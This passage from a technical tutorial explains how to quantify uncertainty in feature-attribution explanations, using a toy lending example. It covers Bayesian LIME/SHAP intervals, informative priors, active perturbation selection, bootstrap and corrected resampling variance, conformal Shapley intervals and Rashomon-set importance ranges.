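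The library estimates each interval from only as many posterior draws as there were perturbations. With 100 perturbations, this alone makes the half-width vary by around 10% from one calculation to the next. Taking more draws would fix this without any more queries to the model. The library also offers a version without the prior on $\phi$, but leaves the prior's term $\hat\phi^{\top}\hat\phi$ in $s^2$, which makes the intervals about a third too wide in the toy model with 100 perturbations.

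The formula gives only an approximate planning figure. An error variance estimated from 200 perturbations is typically off by about 10%, so the 2,870 could reasonably be anything from 2,300 to 3,500. The factor of 4 also depends on how often features keep their values. It should be 4.5 in the toy model, because the weights favour records that resemble Alice's, and 5.3 if a feature keeps its value in only a quarter of the perturbations. A careful analyst would draw the suggested number of perturbations, recompute the interval and draw more if it is still too wide.

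### How often the intervals contain the answer

Slack and colleagues tested coverage by computing 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and checking how often the intervals contained the attribution that the same method gave with 10,000 perturbations.

| Method | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME | 91.4% | 97.2% |
| BayesSHAP | 87.9% | 98.4% |

BayesLIME's intervals have close to the intended 95% coverage in every test. In BayesSHAP's worst result, 12.1% of the intervals missed the true value, more than twice the intended 5%. These are good results for so few perturbations, and users who know about the shortfall can compensate by drawing more.

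The test counts the result of a long run as the right answer, so it only checks whether a short run predicts that result. The toy interval of 0.384 to 0.477 passes because it contains 0.466. A separate and harder test is whether such intervals contain exact Shapley values, or effects that a researcher has planted in the model.

Overall coverage can also hide poor coverage for important features. The prior pulls every attribution towards zero. This does no harm when a feature has no effect, but it shifts a large attribution considerably when there are few perturbations. For the large loan in the toy model, an approximate calculation with 100 random perturbations gives coverage of only about 73%, while an irrelevant feature's interval would contain zero nearly every time. Averaging the two could give a figure fairly close to 95%. An analyst who plans to report the top three features should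 therefore check coverage for large attributions separately.

A 95% interval also applies to one attribution at a time. If an explanation lists ten features and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten intervals contain the true values is about 60%. The posterior describes all the attributions jointly, so we can use it to assess claims about several of them directly. With 100 perturbations in the toy example, the interval for the large loan just touches the one for low savings, which runs from 0.291 to 0.385, but the posterior probability that the loan has the larger attribution is above 99%.

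### Adding outside knowledge

BayesLIME's prior contains almost no information about the features. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, use the same kind of regression for a different purpose, which is to bring in what the analyst already believes. (The names are confusingly similar, and the two groups worked independently.) In a simplified case with one feature and equal weights $w$, BayLIME's attribution is

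$$\hat\phi=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha wn}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\hat\phi_{\text{LIME}}$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the attribution expected in advance, $\lambda$ is the confidence in it, $n$ is the number of perturbations, and $\alpha$ is the precision of the data (one divided by the error variance). The result is a weighted average of $\mu_0$ and LIME's estimate. The analyst can supply $\mu_0$ and $\lambda$, supply all of $\mu_0$, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, or set $\mu_0$ to zero and estimate $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ from the data.

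Zhao and colleagues took their priors from LIME explanations of similar cases, a different explainer, and a tool that searches image classifiers for hidden triggers. To test the priors from similar cases, they explained predictions for houses in a Boston price dataset 200 times each and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. LIME's rankings agreed poorly below about 200 perturbations. Informative priors substantially improved agreement for BayLIME, which did no better than LIME without them. The informative priors also made the explanations less sensitive to the width of LIME's kernel.

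Some of that agreement is automatic, because the prior stays the same in every run. An explainer that ignored the model and repeated the prior would give the same explanation every time. The tests of accuracy are more informative. Zhao and colleagues used two road-sign classifiers with hidden triggers, small patches that force a wrong answer, so the true cause of the error was known. They scored each explanation by its overlap with the patch, where 1 is a perfect match. On one classifier, the detection tool that supplied BayLIME's prior scored 0.000, LIME scored 0.385 and BayLIME scored 0.406. On the other, the scores were 0.150, 0.599 and 0.637. BayLIME's gains over LIME were small but real, even with such poor priors.

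In another test, the prior for ordinary photographs came from Grad-CAM, an explainer that uses the neural network's internal values. The researchers removed or restored the image regions that each explanation ranked highest and tracked the model's confidence. BayLIME did best with roughly 100 to 400 perturbations, the range that matters when each query to the model is slow. Its advantage over LIME shrank as the number of perturbations grew.

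A wrong prior is dangerous partly because it can narrow the interval even when it plainly disagrees with the data. Suppose the prior based on earlier explanations is 0.10 for Alice's loan, and LIME gives 0.47 from 100 perturbations with an average weight of 0.5. The combined attribution is 0.36 if $\lambda/\alpha$ is 20 and 0.17 if it is 200, both settings that Zhao and colleagues used. If the analyst has fixed $\alpha$ in advance, the prior narrows the interval by 15% in the first case and 55% in the second. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", and reply that every Bayesian method depends on trustworthy evidence. They are right, but a lender can't easily tell whether a prior is trustworthy for an unusual applicant. If the model refused Alice for an uncommon reason, a prior built from similar applicants would pull her explanation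 towards the common ones.

Choosing $\lambda$ is also awkward because its influence depends on the units of the output. When the prior came from similar cases, Zhao and colleagues based $\lambda$ on the number of those cases. But in the toy model, where the error variance is about 0.0045, a $\lambda$ of 20 would give the prior only about 0.2% of the weight. Anyone who reports a BayLIME interval should state the prior and show the result without it.

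### Choosing which perturbations to query

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so some of them add little to what earlier ones have already established. Slack and colleagues' alternative, focused sampling, starts with a small random seed set and fits the Bayesian surrogate. It then generates a large pool of candidates without querying the model and computes how uncertain the surrogate's prediction is for each:

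$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat y(z))=s^2\,(1+z^{\top}Vz)\,\frac{N}{N-2}$$

Focused sampling draws a batch from the pool, favouring candidates with high variance, queries the model on that batch, refits the surrogate and repeats. If the early perturbations always changed Alice's loan and savings together, the surrogate couldn't separate their effects. A candidate that changes only one of them would have high variance, so focused sampling would probably pick it.

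Slack and colleagues measured stability by how much an explanation changes between nearly identical inputs, and found that their explanations were 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP, with one exception. Later comparisons are less favourable. *Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning*, a short account of a rival method called EAGLE, reports that focused sampling improved a similar measure only modestly over LIME across five datasets.

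Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, give the full version of EAGLE. It keeps BayesLIME's regression but picks the candidates expected to reduce uncertainty about the attributions most. For a linear surrogate, the expected gain in information from one more perturbation is

$$\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\pi_x(z)\,z^{\top}Vz\right)$$

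so the method simply takes the candidates with the largest $\pi_x(z)\,z^{\top}Vz$. The quantity $z^{\top}Vz$ also drives focused sampling. EAGLE multiplies it by proximity, which stops the sampler from spending queries on records so far from Alice that the regression would barely count them.

In the main experiment, Chugh and colleagues gave each method 500 queries to explain a prediction and compared the top five features across repeated runs on 50 cases per dataset. They scored the similarity of two lists by dividing the number of features they share by the number that appear in either. Identical lists score 1, and lists that differ in one feature score 0.67.

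| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | BayLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.802 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.678 | 0.775 |
| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.663 | 0.822 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.648 | 0.785 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.720 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.739 | 0.825 |

EAGLE beats the other three methods on every dataset. Two methods that report no intervals beat EAGLE on one dataset each. Tilia, which uses a small decision tree as its surrogate, scored 0.834 on COMPAS, and GLIME, which samples closer to the input, scored 0.920 on ImageNet. BayesLIME is hardly more repeatable than LIME, with both averaging 0.70. This is compatible with the 53% gain, which came from comparing neighbouring inputs rather than repeating the same one. But it does mean that adding intervals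 and focused sampling won't by itself stop the top features from changing between runs.

EAGLE also needed fewer queries than BayesLIME. In the large majority of cases, it reached BayesLIME's 500-query score for consistency of signs and rankings after 60 to 240 queries, depending on the dataset. In every case, it matched BayesLIME's reduction in posterior uncertainty after 310 to 390 queries. The second result is less impressive because EAGLE chooses each perturbation to reduce that uncertainty. A tighter posterior also doesn't always mean a better explanation. When Chugh and colleagues strengthened the prior, the posterior kept tightening on all four tabular datasets, but at the strongest setting the explanations became less consistent on three of them.

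None of these measures tests whether an interval contains the right value. Chugh and colleagues do prove a bound on the error of the attributions, under which halving the error takes about four times as many queries. The proof assumes that the model's outputs are linear in the features apart from random noise, an assumption that rules out poor fit.

Poor fit is also a problem for any method that selects its perturbations. In a linear surrogate of this kind, the matrix $V$ depends on which records the explainer has queried, not on the model's outputs, so EAGLE could choose its whole sequence of queries before running the model. Focused sampling uses the outputs only through $s^2$, which is the same for every candidate. Both methods therefore favor unfamiliar combinations of features, whether or not the surrogate is wrong there.

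Selection can also change the attribution itself. Querying one type of record twice as often has the same effect on the fit as doubling its weight, which changes the regression's result unless the surrogate fits perfectly. EAGLE selects nearby records more often and then weights them more heavily in the fit, so its effective neighbourhood is probably smaller than the one the kernel defines. Narrowing the kernel in the toy model raised the loan's attribution from 0.47 to 0.56. Some of EAGLE's stability may come from estimating a more local attribution, and comparing its result with a very long run of ordinary LIME would reveal any shift.

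Whether careful selection is worthwhile depends mostly on how slow the model is. On COMPAS, with a fast random forest, 500 perturbations took 14.6 seconds with BayesLIME, 8.2 seconds with EAGLE and 0.11 seconds with LIME. At LIME's speed, 8.2 seconds is enough for about 36,000 random perturbations, which would make the sampling error roughly eight and a half times smaller than with 500. A lender with a fast model would do better to draw many random perturbations and use the Bayesian regression only to compute the interval. With a large image classifier, the queries can take most of the time. Zhao and colleagues could run only about 100 in 20 seconds, so a method that needs fewer queries can save a lot of time there.

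## Measuring spread by rerunning and resampling

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP produce an interval from a single run, but it covers only sampling noise, and the approach works only for explainers that fit a regression. With any explainer, the analyst can instead change one part of the setup, repeat the calculation and check how much the results change. Changing the explainer's random seed takes the least compute, followed by changing the background data. Changing the training data takes the most, because the lender has to train a new model each time.

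### Rerunning the explainer

Here the model, the case, the background data and the settings all stay fixed. Suppose five SHAP runs with different seeds give Alice's loan size attributions of 0.36, 0.41, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.46. The mean $\bar\phi$ is 0.41 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.041. With $J$ runs, two intervals are possible:

$$\bar\phi\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt J}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\phi\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1J}$$

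The multiplier $t$ is 2.78 for five runs and falls towards 1.96 as the number of runs grows. The first formula gives 0.36 to 0.46, a confidence interval for the average of infinitely many runs. The second gives 0.28 to 0.54, the range in which a sixth run would probably land. A lender needs the first interval if it reports the average of its runs, and the second if it reports a single run.

Five runs are enough for a pilot but give only a rough interval, since the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 35%. With 20 runs the error is about 16%, and with 50 it is 10%. Both formulas assume roughly normal variation. Without that assumption, the analyst can use the range from the lowest to the highest of the $J$ results, which contains the next run's result with probability $(J-1)/(J+1)$. This probability reaches 95% with 39 runs.

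*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) also estimates an explainer's noise from repeated runs. Its formula divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, $J$, instead of $J-1$, which understates the variance by 20% with five runs and by 1% with 100.

Averaging many short runs doesn't always give the same answer as one long run. BayesLIME applies its prior again in each run, so averaging fifty 100-perturbation runs on the toy model would give a very narrow interval around 0.43 instead of the long-run value of 0.467.

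The choice of summary matters too, because some measures can hide problems. Madaan and colleagues scored repeated runs of LIME, KernelSHAP, BayesLIME and CXPlain with seven measures of spread. On diabetes data, they checked whether runs agreed on the top eight features, but the data had only eight features, so agreement was automatic and even random attributions got a perfect score. On synthetic data with 100 features, KernelSHAP's standard deviation was about $3\times10^{45}$, which must be a numerical failure. An analyst who looked only at rankings could have missed it.

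Madaan and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a feature's attribution and its spread, so each feature needs its own margin. To avoid some reruns, they propose a rule that predicts which cases will be stable. For LIME on the diabetes data, only about 3% of the cases it marked as stable were unstable. For KernelSHAP the figure was about 16%, which is probably too high for a lender to skip the reruns.

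Some explainers contain no randomness, so rerunning them gives a spread of zero. That doesn't make their explanations dependable. Hill and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and get the same prediction, yet have different top features because the boundary between the model's two answers is jagged near them. Their method, GPEC, explains many cases and fits a Gaussian process (a flexible curve with error bars) through the attributions. For a new case $x^*$, the variance is

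$$k(x^*,x^*)-k(X,x^*)^{\top}\,[K+\sigma^2I]^{-1}\,k(X,x^*)$$

Here $k$ measures the similarity between cases, $K$ holds the similarities among the cases $X$ that already have explanations, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between reruns. Similarity falls when the boundary near two cases is complicated, so their explanations are weaker evidence about each other and the variance given by the formula rises. The formula uses the positions of the cases but not their attributions, so GPEC flags regions where explanations could easily change, whether or not they do.

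### Resampling the background data

To isolate the effect of the background, the analyst keeps the model and the case fixed and samples enough feature subsets to make the noise from subset sampling negligible. The analyst can then rerun SHAP with fresh background records each time, as Hwang and colleagues did. Bootstrapping the attributions against individual background records, which Merrick and Taly's method already computes, takes less computation because it needs no further queries to the model.

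Suppose the toy lender's background has 100 customers:

| Background customers | Number | Attribution of Alice's large loan |
|---|---|---|
| Small loan, good savings | 20 | 0.40 |
| Small loan, low savings | 10 | 0.60 |
| Large loan, good savings | 40 | 0 |
| Large loan, low savings | 30 | 0 |

The average is 0.14. The analyst draws 100 values from this list with replacement, averages them, and repeats this a few thousand times, which takes about a second. The middle 95% of the averages fall between about 0.10 and 0.18. Merrick and Taly's formula gives the same interval, using the standard deviation of 0.22 across records. If the software returns only the average, the analyst has to rerun the software with perhaps 20 new backgrounds.

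The meaning of the interval depends on the comparison group. If the group is every customer in the lender's file, the lender can use the whole file as background and has nothing left to estimate. If the group is future applicants, the file is itself a sample, so with 1,000 records the margin in this example would still be about ±0.014.

A similar calculation works for global importance, using evaluation records instead of background records. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) calculate permutation importance by averaging the rise in loss for each record. The standard deviation across records gives the margin of error for that average.

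A more elaborate bootstrap can correct for bias and skew, but in *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data* (2021), the correction barely changed the intervals for a Shapley-based measure of global importance. Errors in the fitted model were a bigger problem. Two features that interact in the synthetic data got intervals of −0.034 to 0.14 and −0.047 to 0.037, so neither feature's importance was clearly different from zero. Both features do affect the outcome, but the model greatly underestimated their effects at some values, and resampling records can't correct that error.

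### Retraining on resampled data

The procedure that requires the most computation varies which past customers are in the training data and keeps the learning algorithm, its settings, the explainer, the background and the case fixed. The lender draws a bootstrap sample of its training records, trains a model on it, explains that model's prediction for Alice's application, then repeats these steps.

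For a single attribution, the standard deviation across these models already estimates how much the attribution would vary between training sets. Suppose the lender's model gives the loan an attribution of 0.40, and the attributions from 50 bootstrap models have a standard deviation of 0.06. An approximate 95% interval is 0.40 ± 0.12. Dividing the 0.06 by $\sqrt{50}$ would shrink the margin to 0.017, which is too narrow because training more models on resamples of the same customers doesn't add new customers. The interval describes models that this procedure would train on other samples of customers. It also includes seed noise if the seed changes with each model. Because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original records, the models may be somewhat weaker than the deployed one.

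For global importance, Molnar and colleagues test each retrained model on the records left out of its training sample and average the results. This average, which they call the learner importance, estimates how much models trained by the same algorithm on samples of this size rely on a feature on average. Researchers who want to learn about the world usually need it more than the importance for one fitted model. But if every model misses the same effect, the learner importance misses it too.

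### Why overlapping samples give narrow intervals

The usual standard error of an average over $K$ models is $s/\sqrt K$. It approaches zero as $K$ grows, even if the lender has only 900 customers. The formula is valid for independent results, but models trained on samples from one file share many of their records, and so do their test sets. If each pair of results has correlation $\rho$ and each result has variance $v$, then

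$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right),\qquad \mathbb E[s^2]=v(1-\rho)$$

The shared records push all the results up or down together. Comparing the results with one another can't reveal that common error, so $s^2$ comes out too small. Combining the two equations gives the correct multiplier for $s^2$:

$$\frac1K+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

A single file of data gives no good estimate of $\rho$. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, who studied test error rather than feature importance, replaced it with a simple approximation. They assumed that a model's loss on a test record depends on the record and on the size of the training set, but not on which records the training set contains. Two results are then correlated only because their test sets overlap. With $n_1$ training records and $n_2$ test records, the correlation is $n_2/(n_1+n_2)$,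 and the corrected variance is

$$s^2\left(\frac1K+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)$$

Suppose the lender splits its 900 customers 15 times into 600 for training and 300 for testing. The ordinary multiplier is 1/15, or 0.067. The corrected multiplier is 0.067 + 0.5 = 0.567, which is 8.5 times as large, so the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{8.5}$, or about 2.9.

The correction can change a conclusion. If shuffling loan size raises the error rate by 0.025 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.020 across the 15 models, the ordinary 95% interval is 0.014 to 0.036. The corrected interval is −0.007 to 0.057, which includes zero, so the lender can no longer conclude that its models rely on loan size.

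Even infinitely many repeats would make the corrected standard error only 6% smaller than it is with 15. Nadeau and Bengio likewise found that going beyond 15 repeats did little to increase the power of their tests.

### How well the correction works

Molnar and colleagues tested the correction on synthetic data. They trained each kind of model 15 times on samples from one dataset, computed a 95% interval, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. Bootstrap samples were as large as the dataset, while subsamples contained 63.2% of its records without repeats. The table shows how often the intervals for permutation importance contained the learner importance, across two ways of generating the data and two dataset sizes.

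| Model | Bootstrap | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling | Subsampling, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 25–31% | 67–81% | 21–25% | 59–72% |
| Random forest | 41–47% | 89–94% | 38–43% | 86–91% |
| Decision tree | 42–68% | 90–99% | 34–56% | 81–96% |

When the researchers drew fresh data for every model, intervals from the ordinary formula covered the target 94% to 95% of the time, so the uncorrected intervals fail because the data overlap. The correction is a large improvement, but with a linear model the corrected intervals would still miss the target in a fifth to two-fifths of cases.

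The correction assumes that the choice of training records makes no difference. This suits the present use poorly, because there would then be no spread between models to measure. Linear models probably do worst because overlapping training sets give them very similar coefficients. Two subsamples that each hold 63% of the customers share about 63% of their records, which gives the coefficients a correlation of about 0.63, but the correction assumes only 0.37.

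Adding repeats can therefore make coverage worse. As Molnar and colleagues increased the number of models from 2 to 30, the intervals narrowed and contained the target less often. They recommend about 15 models, and the bootstrap for anyone who would rather have intervals that are too wide than too narrow. The bootstrap needs extra care if the lender also tunes its model on each bootstrap sample, because copies of one customer can end up in both the training and the validation data.

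Leaving out a source of uncertainty can be as damaging as ignoring overlap. Molnar and colleagues also studied partial dependence, the model's average prediction after an analyst gives every record the same value of one feature. For a correctly specified linear model, 95% intervals based on the coefficients' standard errors covered the true value only 34% to 35% of the time, because they left out the noise from averaging over a limited number of records. Corrected intervals from 15 subsampled models covered it 95% of the time.

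### The correction in software

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package that applies the correction to global importance and doesn't compute attributions for single cases. The user chooses a learning algorithm, a performance measure and a resampling method, and the package trains a model on each sample. It averages over several shuffles within each model, then uses the corrected variance to compute an interval across models. It warns users who request fewer than 10 samples. Burk and colleagues pass on Molnar and colleagues' advice to use about 15 repeats, and a later recommendation to use 25 repeats with 90% of the data for training. In the second design, the test set is only 1/9 the size of the training set, so the correction less than doubles the standard error, but smaller test sets make each model's result noisier.

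Their example uses 5,000 synthetic records whose outcome equals $2x_1+x_3$ plus noise. A third feature, $x_2$, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The researchers trained boosted decision trees on 10 subsamples and measured importance as the drop in $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains.

| Feature | Importance | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
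| $x_1$ | 1.621 | 1.556 to 1.685 |
| $x_2$ | 0.0011 | 0.0005 to 0.0017 |
| $x_3$ | 0.381 | 0.358 to 0.403 |

The interval for $x_2$ excludes zero because the trained models use $x_2$ slightly, as a partial substitute for $x_1$. It is not evidence that $x_2$ affects the outcome. Burk and colleagues also ran a conditional test with a random forest, replacing $x_2$ with values plausible given the other features. The test gave no clear evidence that $x_2$ matters (p = 0.11).

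The package can also report the plain 95% range of the results across samples. In the example, this range was wider than the uncorrected interval and narrower than the corrected one. It shows how stable the results are from one split to the next, but it has no guaranteed coverage. Burk and colleagues acknowledge that coverage remains imperfect even with the correction. The method assumes normally distributed importance scores and uses Nadeau and Bengio's rough guess at the correlation. Researchers have mainly tested it on permutation importance, so Burk and colleagues call its use with other measures experimental.

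### Training an explainer with bootstrap copies

Repeated runs of LIME or SHAP are slow when the model is slow. In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) do most of the computation in advance by training a neural network to produce the attributions. For each training record, they mask one feature at a time, for example with zero or the feature's average, and measure how much the model's loss increases. They rescale these increases to sum to 1, and the network learns to predict the resulting shares from the record alone. With $N$ records and $p$ features, this preparation takes $N(p+1)$ model queries. Explaining 100 photographs then took about 35 seconds, compared with more than two hours for LIME or SHAP.

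To get intervals, Schwab and Karlen train several copies of the explainer on bootstrap samples. They report the median attribution across the copies and use percentiles as the ends of the interval. The explained model and the way of masking features stay fixed, so the interval covers only the uncertainty from training the explainer on limited data. It doesn't cover how the attributions would change if the lender retrained the credit model.

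They tested the intervals on 100 images of handwritten digits. For the most important pixels, they compared the width of each 90% interval with the error in the pixel's rank. Wider intervals tended to go with larger errors, even with five copies. This makes the widths useful for deciding which attributions to distrust, but the correlation doesn't test coverage, because intervals ten times too narrow would have the same correlation with the errors. Five copies are too few for a 90% interval, since even the full range of five results would contain a sixth only two-thirds of the time.

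### Splitting the variance in tree ensembles

Random forests and other tree ensembles have two sources of spread that retraining mixes together: the training records and the random choices made while growing the trees. Dubey, Anžel and colleagues (2025), in *UbiQTree*, try to separate them for SHAP values. With $D$ for the dataset and $f$ for the model, they write

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_D[\operatorname{Var}_f(\phi\mid D)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_f(\mathbb E_D[\phi\mid f])}_{\text{epistemic}}-\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb E_D[\phi\mid f],\,\mathbb E_f[\phi\mid D]\big)}_{\text{entanglement}}$$

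"Aleatoric" usually refers to noise in the data that more data cannot remove, and "epistemic" to uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Here, the aleatoric term is the variance from random tree-building on a fixed dataset, which a lender could reduce by growing more trees.

The three terms also don't add up to the total in general. Suppose tree-building contributes a variance of 0.01 to an attribution, and the choice of dataset independently contributes 0.04. The total is 0.05, but the formula gives 0.01 + 0.01 − 0 = 0.02. The standard decomposition has no such problem:

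$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi)=\mathbb E_D[\operatorname{Var}_f(\phi\mid D)]+\operatorname{Var}_D(\mathbb E_f[\phi\mid D])$$

An analyst can estimate both terms by drawing, say, 15 bootstrap datasets and training five forests on each. The variance among forests trained on the same dataset estimates the first term. To estimate the second, the analyst takes the variance among the dataset averages and subtracts a fifth of the first term, as was done for explainer noise in the pilot.

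UbiQTree samples possible models from a tree ensemble with a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over distributions. It then combines them using Dempster–Shafer theory, which assigns degrees of belief to sets of possibilities. Dubey and colleagues conclude from healthcare examples that reducing epistemic uncertainty requires better data and model development. This is plausible, but the size of each uncertainty component is hard to interpret because the formula behind it doesn't balance.

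### Conformal intervals for kinds of data

Conformal inference produces intervals with guaranteed coverage without assuming normal errors. If a hospital has computed a score for 199 patients and a new patient comes from the same population, the new patient's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 200 gaps below, between and above the existing scores. The range from the fifth lowest to the fifth highest score therefore contains it with 95% probability.

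Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, apply this idea to modalities, which are whole kinds of data such as MRI scans. They split the records in half and use the first half to train a separate model on every subset of modalities. For each patient in the second half, they calculate how much each modality reduces the prediction error, using the Shapley formula to divide joint effects among the modalities. They then estimate how the upper and lower percentiles of these values depend on a patient's characteristics, and use those estimates to form an interval for the new patient.

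Unlike ordinary SHAP attributions, these values measure contributions to accuracy, so computing them requires the true outcome. A new patient's outcome is still unknown, so the interval predicts what the value will be. The paper emphasizes uncertainty from training, but the models stay fixed after the first half of the procedure, so the interval doesn't show how much a modality's contribution would change if the hospital retrained them.

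The guarantee holds for finite samples and extends to some reweighted populations, such as one with more older patients. It requires independent records, and coverage can fall below the nominal level by an amount that depends on how strongly the method smooths its percentile estimates. Computation grows quickly with the number of modalities, and nine modalities require 512 subsets. In a test that treated nine patches of a digit image as modalities, Chandy and colleagues therefore trained each network for only one pass through the data.

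Their experiments mainly measure how well a few selected modalities predict the outcome, not how often the intervals contain the right value. On synthetic data with ten modalities, selecting modalities by the upper ends of their intervals came close to the full model's accuracy with considerably fewer modalities. They also predicted cognitive scores for 557 people in an Alzheimer's study from two protein measurements and MRI. Accuracy improved quickly up to two modalities and then levelled off or fell slightly.

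The Alzheimer's study also tests whether each modality matters within groups such as women or people with a particular gene variant. Of the 36 p-values, 14 are 1.00 and 11 are below 0.001. MRI has a p-value of 0.0002 for women and 1.00 for men. Chandy and colleagues interpret the pattern as clinically meaningful, but the test treats values read off one fitted curve as if they were independent measurements. An error in the curve shifts many of these values together, so the standard errors are probably too small. Standard errors for models trained on overlapping samples are too small for much the same reason.

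## Computing the range of importance across equally good models

Retraining on resampled data produces only one model per round, so it finds few of the other models that would fit the same customers just as well. To learn how much a feature's importance can differ between good models, an analyst has to search for those models directly.

### The Rashomon set and its importance range

Fisher and colleagues begin with a model class $\mathcal F$, the collection of models under consideration (all linear models, say), and a reference model that sets the standard of accuracy. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss exceeds the reference model's by no more than a margin $\epsilon$:

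$$\mathcal R_\epsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F\mid L(f)-L(f_{\text{ref}})\le\epsilon\}$$

Here $L(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$. Most later work uses the best model in the class as the reference. The name "Rashomon set" comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. The importance range, which Fisher and colleagues call model class reliance, runs from the lowest permutation importance in the set to the highest.

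If the lower end of the range is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature. To stop using savings, a lender would then have to accept a worse model or try a different class. If the upper end is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and the lender can drop it with little loss in performance, whatever model it chooses later. Both conclusions hold for any learning algorithm that produces models in the class.

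If the range runs from low to high importance, some good models depend on the feature and others hardly use it. The lender's choice of model then determines how much savings matter. A regulator who asks about the deployed model still needs the importance of savings in that model, which is a single number within the range.

The range has no probability attached, unlike a confidence or credible interval. Using it to make a claim about the world requires assuming that at least one good model relies on the feature exactly as much as the real process does. Under that assumption, the range contains the real importance. Fisher and colleagues needed a similar assumption to audit a commercial recidivism score whose formula is secret.

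### Two features that can replace each other

Suppose a lender buys credit scores from two rival agencies. Both scores, $x_1$ and $x_2$, follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.95. The outcome is their average plus random noise with a variance of 1. Consider linear models of the form $wx_1+(1-w)x_2$ and measure loss by squared error. The best model has $w=0.5$ and a loss of 1, all of it due to noise. In general,

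$$\text{loss}=1+0.1\,(w-0.5)^2$$

The factor of 0.1 is small because the two scores nearly always agree, so moving weight from one to the other barely changes the predictions. With a margin of 2%, the loss can be as high as 1.02, so $w$ can be anywhere from 0.053 to 0.947.

If we measure permutation importance as the increase in loss after shuffling $x_1$, it comes to

$$0.05w+1.9w^2$$

The feature's importance is 0.5 for the best model, but it ranges from about 0.01 to 1.75 across the Rashomon set. Measured as a ratio of losses, it is 1.5 for the best model and ranges from 1.01 to 2.72. The range barely changes if the two weights don't have to add up to one. Without the correlation, the same margin would give a range of only 0.4 to 0.6.

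These figures assume we know the true distribution, so collecting more data would not narrow the range. The attributions for a single applicant vary just as much. If an applicant scores 1 on both features, every model in the set predicts exactly 1. But with an average customer as background, SHAP gives $x_1$ an attribution of $w$, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.95 across the set.

A lender can do without one of the two scores but not both, although seeing only the lower ends might lead it to conclude that it needs neither. Shuffling the two scores together raises the loss by 1.95 in each of these models, because it removes all the information about the outcome. The range is also defined for groups of features, so analysts should compute it for groups of strongly correlated features as well as for each feature alone.

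### Choosing the margin

The range for $x_1$ depends heavily on how much extra loss the analyst tolerates:

| Margin | Weights allowed | Importance range of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 to 0.82 | 0.07 to 1.31 |
| 2% | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.01 to 1.75 |
| 2.5% | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.95 |
| 5% | −0.21 to 1.21 | 0 to 2.83 |

The lower end reaches zero once the margin is at least as large as how much worse the model performs using $x_2$ alone, which here is 2.5%. Whether an analyst can report that "some good models ignore this feature" therefore depends partly on the margin. At 5%, the set even includes models that give one score a negative weight, which a lender might reasonably not consider serious alternatives.

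Researchers mostly choose the margin by convention, commonly 1%, 3% or 5%. The amount of data gives a better justification. In this example, the model with $w=0.947$ has a loss 0.02 above the best model's, and the difference between their losses on a single record has a standard deviation of about 0.28. With roughly 780 test records, the expected gap is 1.96 standard errors. With fewer records, a test would usually fail to tell the two models apart, so a 2% margin would be easy to defend. With 100,000 records, a test would easily tell them apart, and the lender would need another reason to treat them as equally good, such as a judgement that a 2% difference doesn't matter in practice.

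The definition of loss matters as much as the margin. Many algorithms add a penalty for complexity to the prediction error, and the margin then applies to the total. If the lender added 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, the 2% range for $x_1$ would shrink to between 0.07 and 1.32, because the penalty favours equal weights.

### Listing every good decision tree

For linear models with squared error, the Rashomon set is an ellipse or its higher-dimensional equivalent, so a simple formula gives the range. In the example with two scores, the ellipse is about six times as long as it is wide, and along its long axis the weight on one score rises as the weight on the other falls. Decision trees have no such formula, and even with 10 yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than $9\times10^{20}$ possible trees.

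*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every decision tree whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. A tree's score is the share of records it misclassifies plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf (each end point where the tree makes a prediction). TreeFARMS first finds the best tree, then builds trees piece by piece and abandons a partial tree as soon as no completion could fall within the margin.

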